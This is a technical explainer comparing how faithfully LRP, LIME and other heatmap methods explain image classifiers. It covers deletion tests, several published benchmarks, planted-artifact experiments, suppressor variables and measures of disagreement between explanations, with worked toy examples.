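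Blücher and colleagues measure how well a network handles a fill by removing regions in random order and averaging the probability of the original class over the removal steps. They call this average the R-OMS (reference-out-of-model-scope) score. A high score means the network still recognizes partly masked images. The score varied most with the choice of fill (a typical spread of 0.188), followed by the number of superpixels (0.074), the network (0.055) and the shape of the superpixels (0.037).

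Looking at the masked images is a poor way to choose a fill, because one that looks unnatural to a person may work well for the network. Patches of uniform color quickly made a standard ResNet-50 stop predicting the image's class, but a ResNet-50 trained with heavily altered pictures had learned to ignore blank patches and remained confident.

The R-OMS score also indicates which direction is more informative. If the probability collapses under random removal, a good heatmap has little room to make it fall faster, and removing the least relevant regions first tells us more. If the probability survives random removal, the reverse is true. Blücher and colleagues combine both directions in the symmetric relevance gain (SRG), the area between the two curves:

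SRG = area under the curve, least relevant first − area under the curve, most relevant first

SRG ranked the explanation methods consistently across 40 ways of masking. The methods included LRP, but the study's main masking-based explanations were Shapley values rather than LIME.

For the three patches with gray fill, using average heights as areas, SRG is 3.75 − 1.75 = 2 for LRP-0 and 3.5 − 1.5 = 2 for LRP-α1β0. The tie is fair because each order is best in one direction. With the half-bright fill, LRP-0 leads by 1.5 to 1.25. Replacing the reversal with a tie and a narrow lead is an improvement, but SRG still doesn't account for the sign of patch 3.

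### Comparisons that include both LRP and LIME

*Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) presents the LATEC benchmark, which is among the largest comparisons to include both LRP and LIME. It ranks 17 attribution methods on 20 measures, 11 of which concern faithfulness. Its image tests use ImageNet, retinal scans and satellite pictures, with two convolutional networks (ResNet-50 and EfficientNet) and one transformer (DeiT).

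| Faithfulness rank on images, out of 17 | LRP | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 11 | 17 |
| Insertion | 14 | 17 |
| Region perturbation | 15 | 16 |
| ROAD | 16 | 10 |
| Sufficiency | 1 | 9 |
| Average of all 11 measures | 12.5 | 14.7 |

LRP and LIME both ranked poorly on average. DeepLIFT SHAP, which averages DeepLIFT over several reference images, did best, with an average rank of 4.8. LRP beat LIME on 10 of the 11 measures. The exception was ROAD, which fits the suspicion that coarse heatmaps score better on ROAD. LRP ranked first on sufficiency, which measures whether images with similar explanations get the same prediction, so reporting only that measure could make LRP look like the most faithful method.

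Klein and colleagues also tested whether the faithfulness measures agreed about a method more than random rankings would. They did for LIME in five of the nine combinations of network and collection, but for LRP in only two. The measures therefore disagreed a lot about LRP, which its average rank of 12.5 doesn't show.

The order of the two methods reversed on other kinds of data. On three-dimensional medical scans, LIME had an average faithfulness rank of 8.8 and LRP 13.0. On point clouds, which represent an object as a set of points in space, LIME was the best of 14 methods with 5.2, and LRP had 9.4. Klein and colleagues attribute LIME's success there to the smaller number of inputs, and advise against using it for images, partly because a good segmentation takes a long time to find.

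These ranks are hard to apply to a particular LRP composite for two reasons. Klein and colleagues chose each method's settings by looking at heatmaps, so plausibility influenced what the faithfulness tests measured. The ranks also combine results from convolutional networks and a transformer, and the transformer needed a different LRP rule, which does not conserve relevance in that model.

*DeepFaith* (Guo, Ding and colleagues, 2025) compares 15 methods on retinal scans and ImageNet, using the same three networks and ten faithfulness measures, and reports the results for each network separately. The table leaves out DeiT on ImageNet because the paper's detailed scores for it are a copy of those for another combination of network and dataset.

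| Images and network | Average rank: LRP / LIME | Deletion, lower is better: LRP / LIME | Insertion, higher is better: LRP / LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal scans, EfficientNet | 4.5 / 8.1 | 0.270 / 0.364 | 0.727 / 0.841 |
| Retinal scans, ResNet-50 | 5.4 / 9.9 | 0.268 / 0.320 | 0.932 / 0.931 |
| Retinal scans, DeiT | 12.0 / 12.3 | 0.589 / 0.466 | 0.707 / 0.689 |
| ImageNet, EfficientNet | 5.0 / 6.6 | 0.138 / 0.231 | 0.506 / 0.593 |
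| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 4.5 / 8.5 | 0.096 / 0.169 | 0.450 / 0.562 |

LRP was among the better methods on the convolutional networks but one of the worst on the transformer. LRP scored better than LIME on deletion for all four convolutional combinations. LIME scored better on insertion for three of them, and the two methods were practically tied on the fourth. On the transformer, LIME scored better on deletion and LRP scored better on insertion.

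The comparison is unfair to LIME, which ran with only ten masks per explanation instead of its package's usual 1,000. Ten masks can determine at most an intercept and the coefficients of nine superpixels, so the regression depends on its penalty. Surprisingly, LIME still did well on insertion, which suggests that doing well on insertion with these settings doesn't require a very precise explanation.

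DeepFaith, a network that learns to produce heatmaps, had the best average rank in every combination. But Guo and colleagues trained it on explanations they had selected with the same ten measures, and its training objective rewards a closely related correlation. Its lead therefore mostly shows that this training worked, and the same applies to LRP rules tuned on a faithfulness score.

The paper also argues that one explanation can be optimal on all ten measures at once. The proof assumes that one explanation's summed attributions best match the effects of removal for every choice of regions. No such explanation exists for the three-patch network. Removing patch 2 lowers the output by 3 points and removing patch 1 lowers it by 2, so patch 2 would need the larger attribution. But removing patches 2 and 3 together leaves the output unchanged, while removing patches 1 and 3 lowers it by 1 point,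 so patch 2 would also need the smaller attribution. Some disagreement among faithfulness measures therefore comes from the network, so better measures won't remove it.

LATEC and DeepFaith use the same networks and share two image collections, but LRP ranked near the bottom in one and near the top in the other. The transformer may explain part of the gap. Differences in LRP settings, competing methods and region size could explain the rest, but neither paper varies these enough to tell.

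Other groups have concluded that explanation methods need to be ranked in more settings. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2024) compares eight methods on six networks and four data sets, removing either the most or the least relevant pixels first. Klotz, Burgert and Demir (2025) question whether measures developed for ordinary photographs suit satellite images, and examine ten such measures on five explanation methods, including LRP and LIME.

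### A possible advantage for LIME

LIME fits its coefficients to the network's scores for masked images, and a deletion test evaluates them using the same kind of scores. If both use the same superpixels and the same fill, LIME has in effect been fitted to the test data. This gives it an advantage over LRP, which is computed without masked images.

In the small network, LIME's coefficients with a very narrow kernel equal the losses from removing each patch alone. Its top patch is therefore always the one whose removal lowers the score most, which gives LIME an advantage in the first step of a deletion test.

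*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) also points out that a brute-force search could find the removal order that scores best on the test. That order would be a valid explanation, closely related to explaining by occlusion. A method that masks regions therefore already partly optimizes the test score, regardless of how well the masked images represent the network's normal behavior.

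The test is still useful for comparing the two methods. LIME deserves credit if the question is what happens when a region turns gray, but the result cannot then show that LIME better describes how the network computed its score for the intact image. Few masks, unsuitable superpixels or a different fill can also outweigh LIME's advantage, which is easy to lose: LIME ranked last on deletion in LATEC.

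A fairer comparison uses regions and a fill that LIME did not use. For example, if LIME used superpixels filled with their mean color, the test can use a regular grid with blurred content. If LIME leads only when the test uses LIME's own settings, the lead comes from those shared settings. Both methods also have to rank the same regions. For LRP, this means averaging the relevance over the pixels in each region, since a sum would favor large regions.

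### Running the test and reporting it

A sensible minimum for comparing two explanations of the same network is two fills and both directions, which gives four results per image. If one explanation scores better on all four for most images, the tester can call it better at finding regions whose removal matters. If the results conflict, averaging them into one rank would hide the conflict, which is the most useful finding.

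For a single explanation, the best reference is a set of about 100 random orders of the same regions. If the heatmap's order gives a larger area than 95 of them, that is reasonable evidence that it reflects something about the network. The three-patch network has only six possible orders, and LRP-0's is the second best for deletion. An edge map is a useful second reference, as in the randomization test.

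Readers can't interpret a deletion or insertion score without knowing several choices:

- the fill value, and how far the score falls under random removal with that fill
- the direction of removal, and whether large or small values are better
- the size and shape of the regions, and how the tester combined the pixels' attributions within them
- the share of the image removed before the test stopped
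- whether the score was a logit or a probability, and for which class
- whether the test used the original network or a retrained or fine-tuned one
- the settings of each explanation method
- the number of images, and how much the result varied between them

How the software treats signs also belongs on the list. Some software ranks regions by absolute attribution, which discards patch 3's correct minus sign and turns LRP-0's 4, 3 and −3 into 4, 3 and 3. If the software then breaks the tie by deleting patch 3 before patch 2, the scores during deletion become 4, 2, 3 and 0, and LRP-0's area over the curve falls from 2.25 to 1.75.

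## Testing on images where the right answer is known

A deletion score partly reflects how the network reacts to damaged pictures. Testers can avoid this by building the data or the network so that the prediction has to depend on a known feature, then checking whether the heatmap marks that feature. Two famous cases, one for LIME and one for LRP, made the idea popular, but neither was a systematic test.

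### The husky and the horse

Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They picked 20 training photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did, then trained a logistic regression on features of these photographs from the first pooling layer of Google's Inception network. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

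Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken a machine learning course first saw ten predictions, eight of them correct. The two mistakes were on pictures of a wolf without snow and a husky on snow. The students answered questions about the classifier, looked at LIME explanations of the same ten predictions, and answered the questions again.

| Students, out of 27 | Before the explanations | After |
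|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 | 3 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible feature | 12 | 25 |

LIME helped these students notice a large, visible flaw, but 12 of them had already thought of snow, and the two mistakes were a strong hint. The study had no control group that looked at the pictures again without explanations, and nobody rated a sound classifier, so some of the lost trust may be unrelated to the snow. Because the study planted only one flaw, we also can't estimate from it how often LIME would miss one.

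Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, used LRP to find a real flaw in a classifier trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs. On some horse pictures, the relevance was concentrated on a copyright tag in the lower left corner. About a fifth of the horse pictures carry such a tag, which had gone unnoticed. When the researchers cut out the tag, the horse prediction became much weaker, and when they pasted it onto a picture of a Ferrari, the prediction changed from "car" to "horse".

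The edits are the convincing evidence because they establish the flaw without relying on the heatmap. However, this classifier used Fisher vectors, an older technique that statistically summarizes many small local features, rather than a convolutional network. The team also fine-tuned a deep neural network on the same photographs. The network's heatmap marked the horse and rider, and removing the tag left its prediction almost unchanged.

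Other networks can learn the shortcut from the same data. *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020) reports that the tag had high relevance in a horse picture for a VGG-16 trained on these photographs. The tag stood out even in a cautious heatmap that showed a low percentile of each pixel's relevance instead of a typical value.

The horse example, like the husky one, can't be used to measure how often explanation methods miss flaws. LRP found this tag, but nobody knows how many other shortcuts the classifier had. To measure the miss rate, testers need many networks whose flaws they already know.

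### When the answer is really known

Putting a feature into the training data does not guarantee that the network will use it. *AttributionLab* (2023) describes a network trained on images with informative objects both in the center and at the edge. The network reached 100% training accuracy using only the objects at the edge. A faithful heatmap would therefore highlight only those objects, and a tester who expected it to highlight both would wrongly give it a lower score.

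Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, found a similar problem in an earlier benchmark of dogs and birds on matching backgrounds. Its designers had assumed that the network relied on the background alone, but a network trained on those pictures could classify them from the animal alone, the background alone, or both. Zhou and colleagues therefore force the network to use the planted feature:

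1. Take pictures from two classes and flip each label with a probability of one half, so that the original content no longer predicts the label.
2. Add an artifact, such as a watermark, to every picture whose new label is positive.
3. Train a network on the result.

Without the artifact, a classifier can get at most half of the new labels right on average, so a network that reaches 95% on a reasonably large set of new pictures must be using the artifact. In general, if each label is kept with probability r, the limit without the artifact is the larger of r and 1 − r.

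In one study, researchers trained 100 ResNet-34 networks, each on a pair of similar bird species with one of five artifacts: a watermark, blur, a brightness change, a hue shift or pixel noise. About 70 networks exceeded 95% accuracy. For these, the region changed by the artifact should have received nearly all of the attribution, but none of the five explanation methods tested, which included LIME, achieved this consistently. SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, did best. When the changed region covered 40% of the image, SHAP put 69% of the attribution there on average, compared with 40% for a random heatmap. The study did not include LRP.

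The correct region can include places where there is no artifact. If positive images have a watermark at the top and negative ones have it at the bottom, a network can recognize a negative image by the empty space at the top. Zhou and colleagues therefore define the correct region as every place where an artifact could have appeared.

Even that may be too strict for some artifacts. A network might detect a brightened region by comparing it with the rest of the picture. A faithful heatmap should then mark the rest too, even though it carries no information about the label. This is less of a worry for a watermark, which a network can recognize without using the rest of the picture.

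The alternative is to test on a model whose workings are known. *AttributionLab* designs the network along with the data, though it warns that results from designed networks alone may be biased. Ribeiro and colleagues took a similar approach with text, training logistic regressions and decision trees that used at most ten words for any product review, so the correct words were known. LIME recovered more than 90% of them. Removing words one at a time worked much worse on the trees, because a single removal often had no effect. This is good evidence for LIME on small models with natural units such as words, but images also require a segmentation and a fill color, which are where LIME has most trouble.

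Newer image benchmarks still rely partly on assumptions about which pixels the network uses. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026), a paper on Grad-CAM and related methods, places filled and empty circles, squares and triangles on crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* books. The training and test scenes differ, so memorizing backgrounds helps little, and it is reasonable to expect the network to use the shape. But the network could tell a square from a circle by one corner, while the reference heatmap covers the whole shape.

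### LRP on questions about objects

The most detailed benchmark for LRP is CLEVR-XAI, from *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*. Each of its 10,000 computer-generated pictures shows 3 to 10 simple objects on a gray surface. The network answers questions about them, such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" For the 39,761 simple questions, each about a single object, a correct heatmap should put most of its relevance on that object. The network answers 98.2% of these questions correctly, and the test uses only those.

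The benchmark has two scores. Mass accuracy is the share of all relevance that falls on the object. Rank accuracy is the share of the K most relevant pixels that lie on the object, where K is the number of pixels the object covers.

| Method, simple questions | Mass accuracy | Rank accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LRP-α1β0 with the zB-rule in the first layer | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| LRP-α1β0 in every layer | 0.80 | 0.69 |
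| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Gradient times input | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.17 |

The researchers also repeated the test with only the questions about color, since a network can find an object's color only on the object. LRP's mass accuracy was 0.87, so the assumption about where the answer lies seems sound. They then took 100,000 more complex questions and left out those that involve counting. On the rest, LRP's mass accuracy was still 0.82 by the strictest definition of the relevant objects.

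LRP leads by a wide margin, but the table shows each method at its best. The researchers tried several rules or settings for each method and ten ways of merging the color channels, then chose the best using the benchmark itself. They tuned every method this way, so tuning alone doesn't explain LRP's lead. LRP did very poorly with LRP-ε in every layer, and integrated gradients fell to 0.27 on both scores when its path started from a black image instead of the average color. One of the three authors also co-wrote the original LRP paper.

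The merging method also affects mass accuracy, which was usually highest when the relevance was squared. If the object's pixels each have a relevance of 2 and an equal number of background pixels each have 1, the object holds 67% of the relevance before squaring and 80% after. Squaring also removes minus signs, so the score can't be used to tell whether a rule has turned opposing evidence into support.

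These results seem to contradict Sixt and colleagues, who found that LRP-α1β0 produces nearly the same heatmap for every class. The CLEVR-XAI study suggests that the problem may appear only in very deep networks. That is unlikely, since Sixt and colleagues observed it in a network with six layers.

CLEVR-XAI changes the question rather than the class, which may explain why LRP can score well on it even if the choice of output has no influence on the heatmap. The question joins the image features partway through the network, so a new question changes the activations that LRP uses to divide the relevance. This can move the heatmap to another object. In an ordinary classifier, the activations for an image are the same whichever class is explained. A high score on CLEVR-XAI therefore doesn't show that LRP heatmaps differ between classes, and comparing them is still necessary.

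LIME was not part of the study, which concentrated on methods that need no random sampling.

### LIME on artificial birds

*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) tests LIME on 50 invented bird species, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail. The software that draws the birds can leave out any part, and the training set includes birds with missing parts. Removing a wing therefore avoids the main objection to deletion tests, which is that they produce images unlike those the network was trained on.

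The benchmark first turns a heatmap into a list of important parts. It then checks whether these parts are enough to identify the species, whether the prediction stays the same when only they remain, and whether it changes when they are removed. A heatmap that marks everything would do well on these three checks, so the benchmark's completeness score averages them with a fourth score for leaving unimportant parts and background objects unmarked.

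| Completeness, from 0 to 1 | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| LIME | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| Gradient times input | 0.84 | 0.58 |

LIME did well here, although it ranked poorly in the large deletion benchmarks. It was less selective on ResNet-50 than on VGG-16, marking about 22% of the parts and background objects whose removal hardly affected the logit, compared with 8% on VGG-16. The cutoff for calling a part important was the one that best balanced marking too little against marking too much, so these numbers are also somewhat favorable.

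The overall scores in the same study are misleading for LIME. They average completeness, correctness and contrastivity, and LIME averages only about 0.3 because it gets 0 for the last two. These zeros mean "not defined", because the benchmark treats a LIME explanation as a map of important and unimportant pixels and ignores the coefficients needed to rank the parts. Keeping the coefficients would make it possible to calculate both scores.

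Correctness compares the attribution of each part with the drop in the logit when only that part is missing. It is ½ + ½ρ, where ρ is the rank correlation between the two, so a score of 0.5 means no correlation. Integrated gradients scored 0.67 on VGG-16 and 0.59 on ResNet-50, which correspond to correlations of 0.34 and 0.18. The methods identified the important parts much more reliably than they ranked them.

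In the three-patch network, LRP-0 scores 0.75 on this measure for the image 111, because it ranks patch 1 above patch 2. LRP-α1β0 scores a perfect 1, although it gives patch 3 the wrong sign. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that comparing parts one at a time assumes a simplified model that treats each part separately. Their images solve the problem of unfamiliar pictures but not that of interactions between parts.

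The study's only LRP result comes from a variant for transformers, so it can't be used to rate LRP on convolutional networks. The results for gradient times input give some indication of how the closely related LRP-0 might perform.

### Suppressor variables

Some inputs help a model even though they carry no information about the class on their own. Statisticians call them suppressor variables, because the model uses them to suppress noise in other inputs. For example, part of a photograph's background may show the lighting, which lets a network correct for its effect on the object's brightness.

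Suppose a model has to predict y from two inputs:

x1 = y + d

x2 = d

Let x1 = y + d and x2 = d, where d is a disturbance unrelated to y. The best model is f = x1 − x2, because the disturbance cancels and leaves y. If y = 1 and d = 2, the inputs are 3 and 2 and the score is 1. LRP-0 and LIME with a fill of zero and no penalty both give contributions of 3 for x1 and −2 for x2, even though x2 alone contains no information about y.

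Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, regard the −2 as an error because they count an input as important only if it is statistically associated with what is being predicted. They argue that people often expect this of a heatmap, and that a doctor who sees a highlighted region may conclude that it is related to the disease. They also consider faithfulness a potentially circular standard, since a faithfulness test can itself be used as an explanation method, and that method also gives weight to suppressors.

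On the other reading, the −2 correctly describes the model. Replacing x2 with zero raises the score from 1 to 3, an error of 2 points. If x2 came from a sensor that could fail, an engineer would need to know that the model depends on it. A linear model fitted to Hooker and colleagues' artificial data depends on suppressors in the same way.

Which method passes depends on the reading chosen. Under the first, a good explanation puts all its attribution on x1. Under the second, the attribution it gives each input matches the drop in score when that input is set to zero.

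| Inputs | Explanation | x1 | x2 | Share of absolute attribution on x1 | Matches the losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y = 1, d = 2 | LRP-0, LIME | 3 | −2 | 60% | yes |
| y = 1, d = 2 | LRP-α1β0 | 1 | 0 | 100% | no |
| y = 1, d = −2 | LRP-0, LIME | −1 | 2 | 33% | yes |
| y = 1, d = −2 | LRP-α1β0 | 0 | 1 | 0% | no |

When d is 2, LRP-α1β0 looks perfect under the first reading because it ignores negative contributions, but it has not detected that x2 is a suppressor. When d is −2, the contribution of x2 is positive, and the rule gives x2 all the relevance. If the disturbances in a benchmark all happened to have the sign that makes their contributions negative, the rule would score well without detecting suppressors.

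An explanation can satisfy the first reading by using the data as well as the model. One approach measures how much each input changes, on average, as the prediction changes. In the example, x1 rises by 1 when the prediction rises by 1, and x2 does not change, so x1 gets a score of 1 and x2 a score of 0 in every image. Clark and colleagues report that methods based on this idea did well on linear problems but generalized poorly to most nonlinear ones, particularly when the object's position varied.

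The benchmark uses 64-by-64-pixel images containing T-shaped and L-shaped blocks. It has four tasks, one linear and three nonlinear, each with three backgrounds: independent noise, smoothed noise and photographs. Smoothing makes neighboring pixels similar, so a pixel beside the block carries information about the noise under the block and can serve as a suppressor. The study compares 16 explanation methods, including LRP and LIME, on correctly classified images. Its scores include the share of absolute attribution that falls on the blocks and how far the attribution would have to move to reach them.

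No method was best overall. Smoothed backgrounds lowered the scores in most cases, as Clark and colleagues had predicted. With these backgrounds, an edge detector beat nearly all the explanation methods on two of the tasks. LIME often failed to produce sensible explanations.

This is weaker evidence against LRP and LIME than it seems. The study mostly used the default settings of Captum, a software library. Its default LRP is LRP-ε, the variant that did poorly on CLEVR-XAI. For LIME, Captum treats each pixel as a separate feature unless the user supplies superpixels, so it must estimate 4,096 coefficients for every picture. The task also favored the edge detector, because a block on a smooth background has the sharpest edges in the picture.

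The drop on smoothed backgrounds also has two possible causes. The explanations may have become worse, or the networks may have learned to use the background, in which case a faithful heatmap should show it. Either would lower the scores. Changing the background pixels and measuring the effect on the prediction would help to tell them apart.

The second reading is right for someone who wants to know what a network uses. Whether x2 is associated with y is a question about the data, and we can answer it by computing a correlation, without a network. But Clark and colleagues are right that readers confuse the two questions. A caption should say that the network used a highlighted region, not that the region is a sign of the disease.

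### Flaws that nobody suspects

In most of these tests, the tester knows where to look, but someone checking a new network usually doesn't. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied the second situation in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They tied one class to a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background, and trained networks on the altered pictures.

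To confirm that a network relied on the artifact, they added it to pictures that the network had assigned to other classes and counted how often the prediction switched to the artifact's class. They called a network flawed if this happened more than 85% of the time, and normal if it happened less than 10% of the time for every artifact and class. They did not test LRP or LIME, but the design would suit both.

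When the pictures contained the tag, the heatmaps of flawed networks marked it, but so did those of normal networks. The table gives the SSIM between each heatmap and an ideal one that marks only the tag.

| Pictures and method | Network that uses the tag | Network that does not |
|---|---|---|
| Hands, gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Hands, integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Hands, guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 |
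| Dogs, gradient | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Dogs, integrated gradients | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Dogs, guided backpropagation | 0.88 | 0.81 |

For the dogs, the normal network's gradient heatmap looked more like proof of the flaw than the flawed network's did. A bright tag in a heatmap is therefore only a reason to test whether the network relies on the tag.

*Feature salience* (2026) offers a possible reason for such false alarms. It compares explanations from LRP-ε, LRP-αβ and three other methods on pictures with and without watermarks, and on lighter and darker pictures. It concludes that explanations depend on how conspicuous a feature is rather than on how informative it is for the task. If so, a white tag on a dark X-ray may receive attribution simply because it is bright.

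The opposite problem arises when none of the inspected pictures contains the artifact, because even a perfectly faithful heatmap can't mark a tag that isn't there. Adebayo and colleagues compared heatmaps from flawed and normal networks on such pictures and concluded that the heatmaps gave no useful warning. The SSIM between the two networks' heatmaps was only 0.32 to 0.42 for the gradient and integrated gradients, so the heatmaps did differ. But noise also lowers SSIM, and a difference between two heatmaps doesn't show what the flaw is. Even testers who knew about the background blur found it hard to detect.

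In the study, 200 people also said whether they would recommend a dog classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine learning model before. Only some participants knew that the classifier might rely on an irrelevant signal.

| Median rating of the flawed classifier | Not warned | Warned |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmap (gradients averaged over noisy copies) | 3 | 3 |
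| Scores for concepts chosen in advance | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training pictures | 3 | 3 |

Even without a warning, the explanations made people more cautious, lowering the median from 4 to 3. A 3 is not a rejection, though, and only participants who were warned and given the concept scores had a lower median. These results are less encouraging than those of the husky study, which asked students to guess how the classifier worked and showed them two revealing mistakes.

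*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a way to compare different types of explanation on this task and argues, more optimistically, that some may be effective at detecting unknown flaws. A practical difficulty is that a person checking a network normally has no sound copy to compare it with.

Comparing many heatmaps may help more than studying each one more closely. Lapuschkin and colleagues developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which computes LRP heatmaps for all pictures of a class and groups similar heatmaps. For the horse classifier, it found four groups. The heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider in one group, hurdles and other riding equipment in another, and the copyright tag in the remaining two, one for upright pictures and one for wide pictures.

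SpRAy also found a flaw in the deep network, which had not relied on the tag. The network accepts only square pictures, so the researchers had padded the others. Pictures of airplanes mostly had plain blue sky at the edges, and the network had learned to recognize airplanes partly by the padding. The team had already inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand without noticing this. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output, which confirmed the flaw.

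The heatmaps contained the clue, but people didn't recognize it. People therefore miss unknown flaws partly because of how they read heatmaps, and better propagation rules would not fix that. With grouping, a person must still decide which groups look suspicious, and the method can find only flaws that leave a visible pattern.

### Planting a flaw in one's own data

A tester can estimate how often LRP or LIME would miss a flaw by repeating the experiment on similar data.

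1. Choose several artifacts that could plausibly occur, such as a tag, a colored border and a slight blur. Include small ones.
2. For each artifact, fine-tune one copy of the network on pictures in which only one class carries it, and another copy on pictures in which it appears at random.
3. Add the artifact to new pictures from other classes and count how often each copy switches to the artifact's class. Keep the pair only if the first copy usually switches and the second rarely does.
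4. Explain the artifact's class on pictures that contain the artifact, with the same settings for both copies.
5. Record the share of absolute attribution that falls on the artifact, next to the share of the picture it covers.

The tester can use the second copy to set a threshold, counting an artifact as found if its share exceeds the share in 95% of that copy's heatmaps. The rate of missed flaws is the fraction of the first copy's heatmaps in which the artifact's share stays below this threshold. This rate will differ between artifacts, and averaging the rates for a tag and a blur would hide that useful difference.

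LIME should be tested with the segmentation used in practice. Drawing a superpixel around the planted tag would make the test too easy, because nobody will draw one around a tag they don't know about.

If heatmaps of the network in use highlight a particular tag or border, step 3 is also the best way to check whether the network relies on it. Adding the suspected artifact to a hundred pictures and removing it from a hundred others tests this directly, without retraining or further heatmaps.

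## Measuring how far two explanations of one prediction disagree

LRP and LIME often highlight different parts of the same image. A measure of their disagreement means little if the two heatmaps explain different outputs or use different regions, and it can also miss the disagreement that matters most. In the three-patch network, for example, LIME with a very narrow kernel and LRP-α1β0 have a perfect rank correlation, even though patch 3 counts against the class in one explanation and for it in the other.

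### Making two heatmaps comparable

LRP gives every pixel a number, while LIME gives one to every superpixel. Four steps remove the avoidable differences:

1. Explain the logit of the same class with both methods.
2. Add up the LRP relevance inside each LIME superpixel, so that both explanations have one number per superpixel.
3. Keep the signs in both explanations or drop them in both.
4. Compare both with the same kind of absence, as far as the methods allow.

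Step 2 uses a sum because a LIME coefficient describes the effect of a whole superpixel. Garreau and Mardaoui summed integrated gradients in the same way. A deletion test needs the average instead. Xu, Anguita and colleagues suggest averaging the absolute values in each square patch in *Ensembling Post-Hoc Image Explanations*, which can rank the regions differently.

Suppose patches 1 and 3 of the small network form one superpixel. Their LRP-0 relevances, 4 and −3, add up to 1, and patch 2 has a relevance of 3. LIME with equal weights also gives 1 for the superpixel and 3 for patch 2, so the two methods agree exactly. If we instead average the absolute values of the LRP-0 relevances, the superpixel gets 3.5 and ranks above patch 2.

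This perfect agreement also depends on the regions being coarse. With three separate patches, LRP-0 gives 4, 3 and −3, while LIME gives 2.5, 2.5 and −1.5, so a report of agreement should include the number of regions.

Step 4 is harder because LRP-0 implicitly compares the input with zero. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (Koenen and Wright, 2024) shows how much that choice can matter. In one example, a variable with an average of 2 adds its own value to the output. When the variable equals 2, its contribution is 2 compared with zero but 0 compared with the average.

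The closest LIME counterpart to LRP-0 therefore fills removed superpixels with the color that the network receives as zero. This color is often gray rather than black, because many image networks first subtract the average training color. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists the reference among five choices that define an attribution method. Some of the other choices, such as LRP's propagation rule and LIME's distribution of masks, exist in only one of the two methods, so the methods can never be matched completely.

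### Six measures of agreement

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) first asked 25 data scientists what they regard as disagreement between explanations. Twenty-one named a difference in the top features, 19 a difference in signs, 18 a difference in the order of the top features, and 16 a difference in the order of particular features they cared about. Twenty-four said that the raw values from different methods are not comparable.

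The researchers turned these answers into six measures, none of which uses the raw values. For images, the features are superpixels or other regions.

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Feature agreement | number of regions in both top-k lists, divided by k |
| Rank agreement | number of regions at the same position in both top-k lists, divided by k |
| Sign agreement | number of regions in both top-k lists with the same sign, divided by k |
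| Signed rank agreement | number of regions at the same position with the same sign, divided by k |
| Rank correlation | Spearman's correlation between the two orders of a chosen set of regions |
| Pairwise rank agreement | share of pairs in a chosen set that both explanations put in the same order |

The top-k lists rank regions by the size of their attributions and ignore the signs, so strong evidence against the class can come first. Without ties, Spearman's correlation is

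1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of regions and d is the difference between a region's two ranks. LRP-0 ranks the three patches 1, 2, 3 and LRP-α1β0 ranks them 2, 1, 3. Two patches differ by one rank each, so the correlation is 1 − 12/24 = 0.5.

The next table compares LRP-0 (4, 3, −3), LRP-α1β0 (1.33, 1.67, 1) and LIME with a very narrow kernel (2, 3, −3). In the top-k lists, patches with equal absolute values appear in numerical order.

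| Measure | LRP-0 and LRP-α1β0 | LIME and LRP-α1β0 | LRP-0 and LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement, k = 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Rank agreement, k = 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Sign agreement, k = 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Signed rank agreement, k = 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Sign agreement, k = 3 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Rank correlation, signs kept | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Rank correlation, absolute values | 0 | 0 | −1 |
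| Pairwise rank agreement, signs kept | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |

LIME and LRP-α1β0 have a rank correlation of 1 because they rank the patches in the same order, with patch 3 last. The correlation uses only the order of the scores, so it doesn't distinguish a last-place score of −3 from one of 1. Sign agreement detects this difference in sign, but only if k is large enough to include patch 3. At k = 2, LRP-0 and LRP-α1β0 have perfect sign agreement even though they disagree about the sign of patch 3.

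Dropping the signs creates the opposite problem. LRP-0 and LIME agree on the sign of every patch and differ only in the size of the score they assign to patch 1. Yet the rank correlation of their absolute values is −1, because patch 1 ranks highest in one explanation and lowest in the other.

Reporting sign agreement over all regions alongside the signed rank correlation would reveal both problems. For real images, it makes sense to leave out regions with attributions near zero, since their signs may be noise.

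Many image studies instead report the Jaccard index (intersection over union) of the top regions. If both explanations list the same number of regions, a Jaccard index of J corresponds to a feature agreement of 2J/(1 + J).

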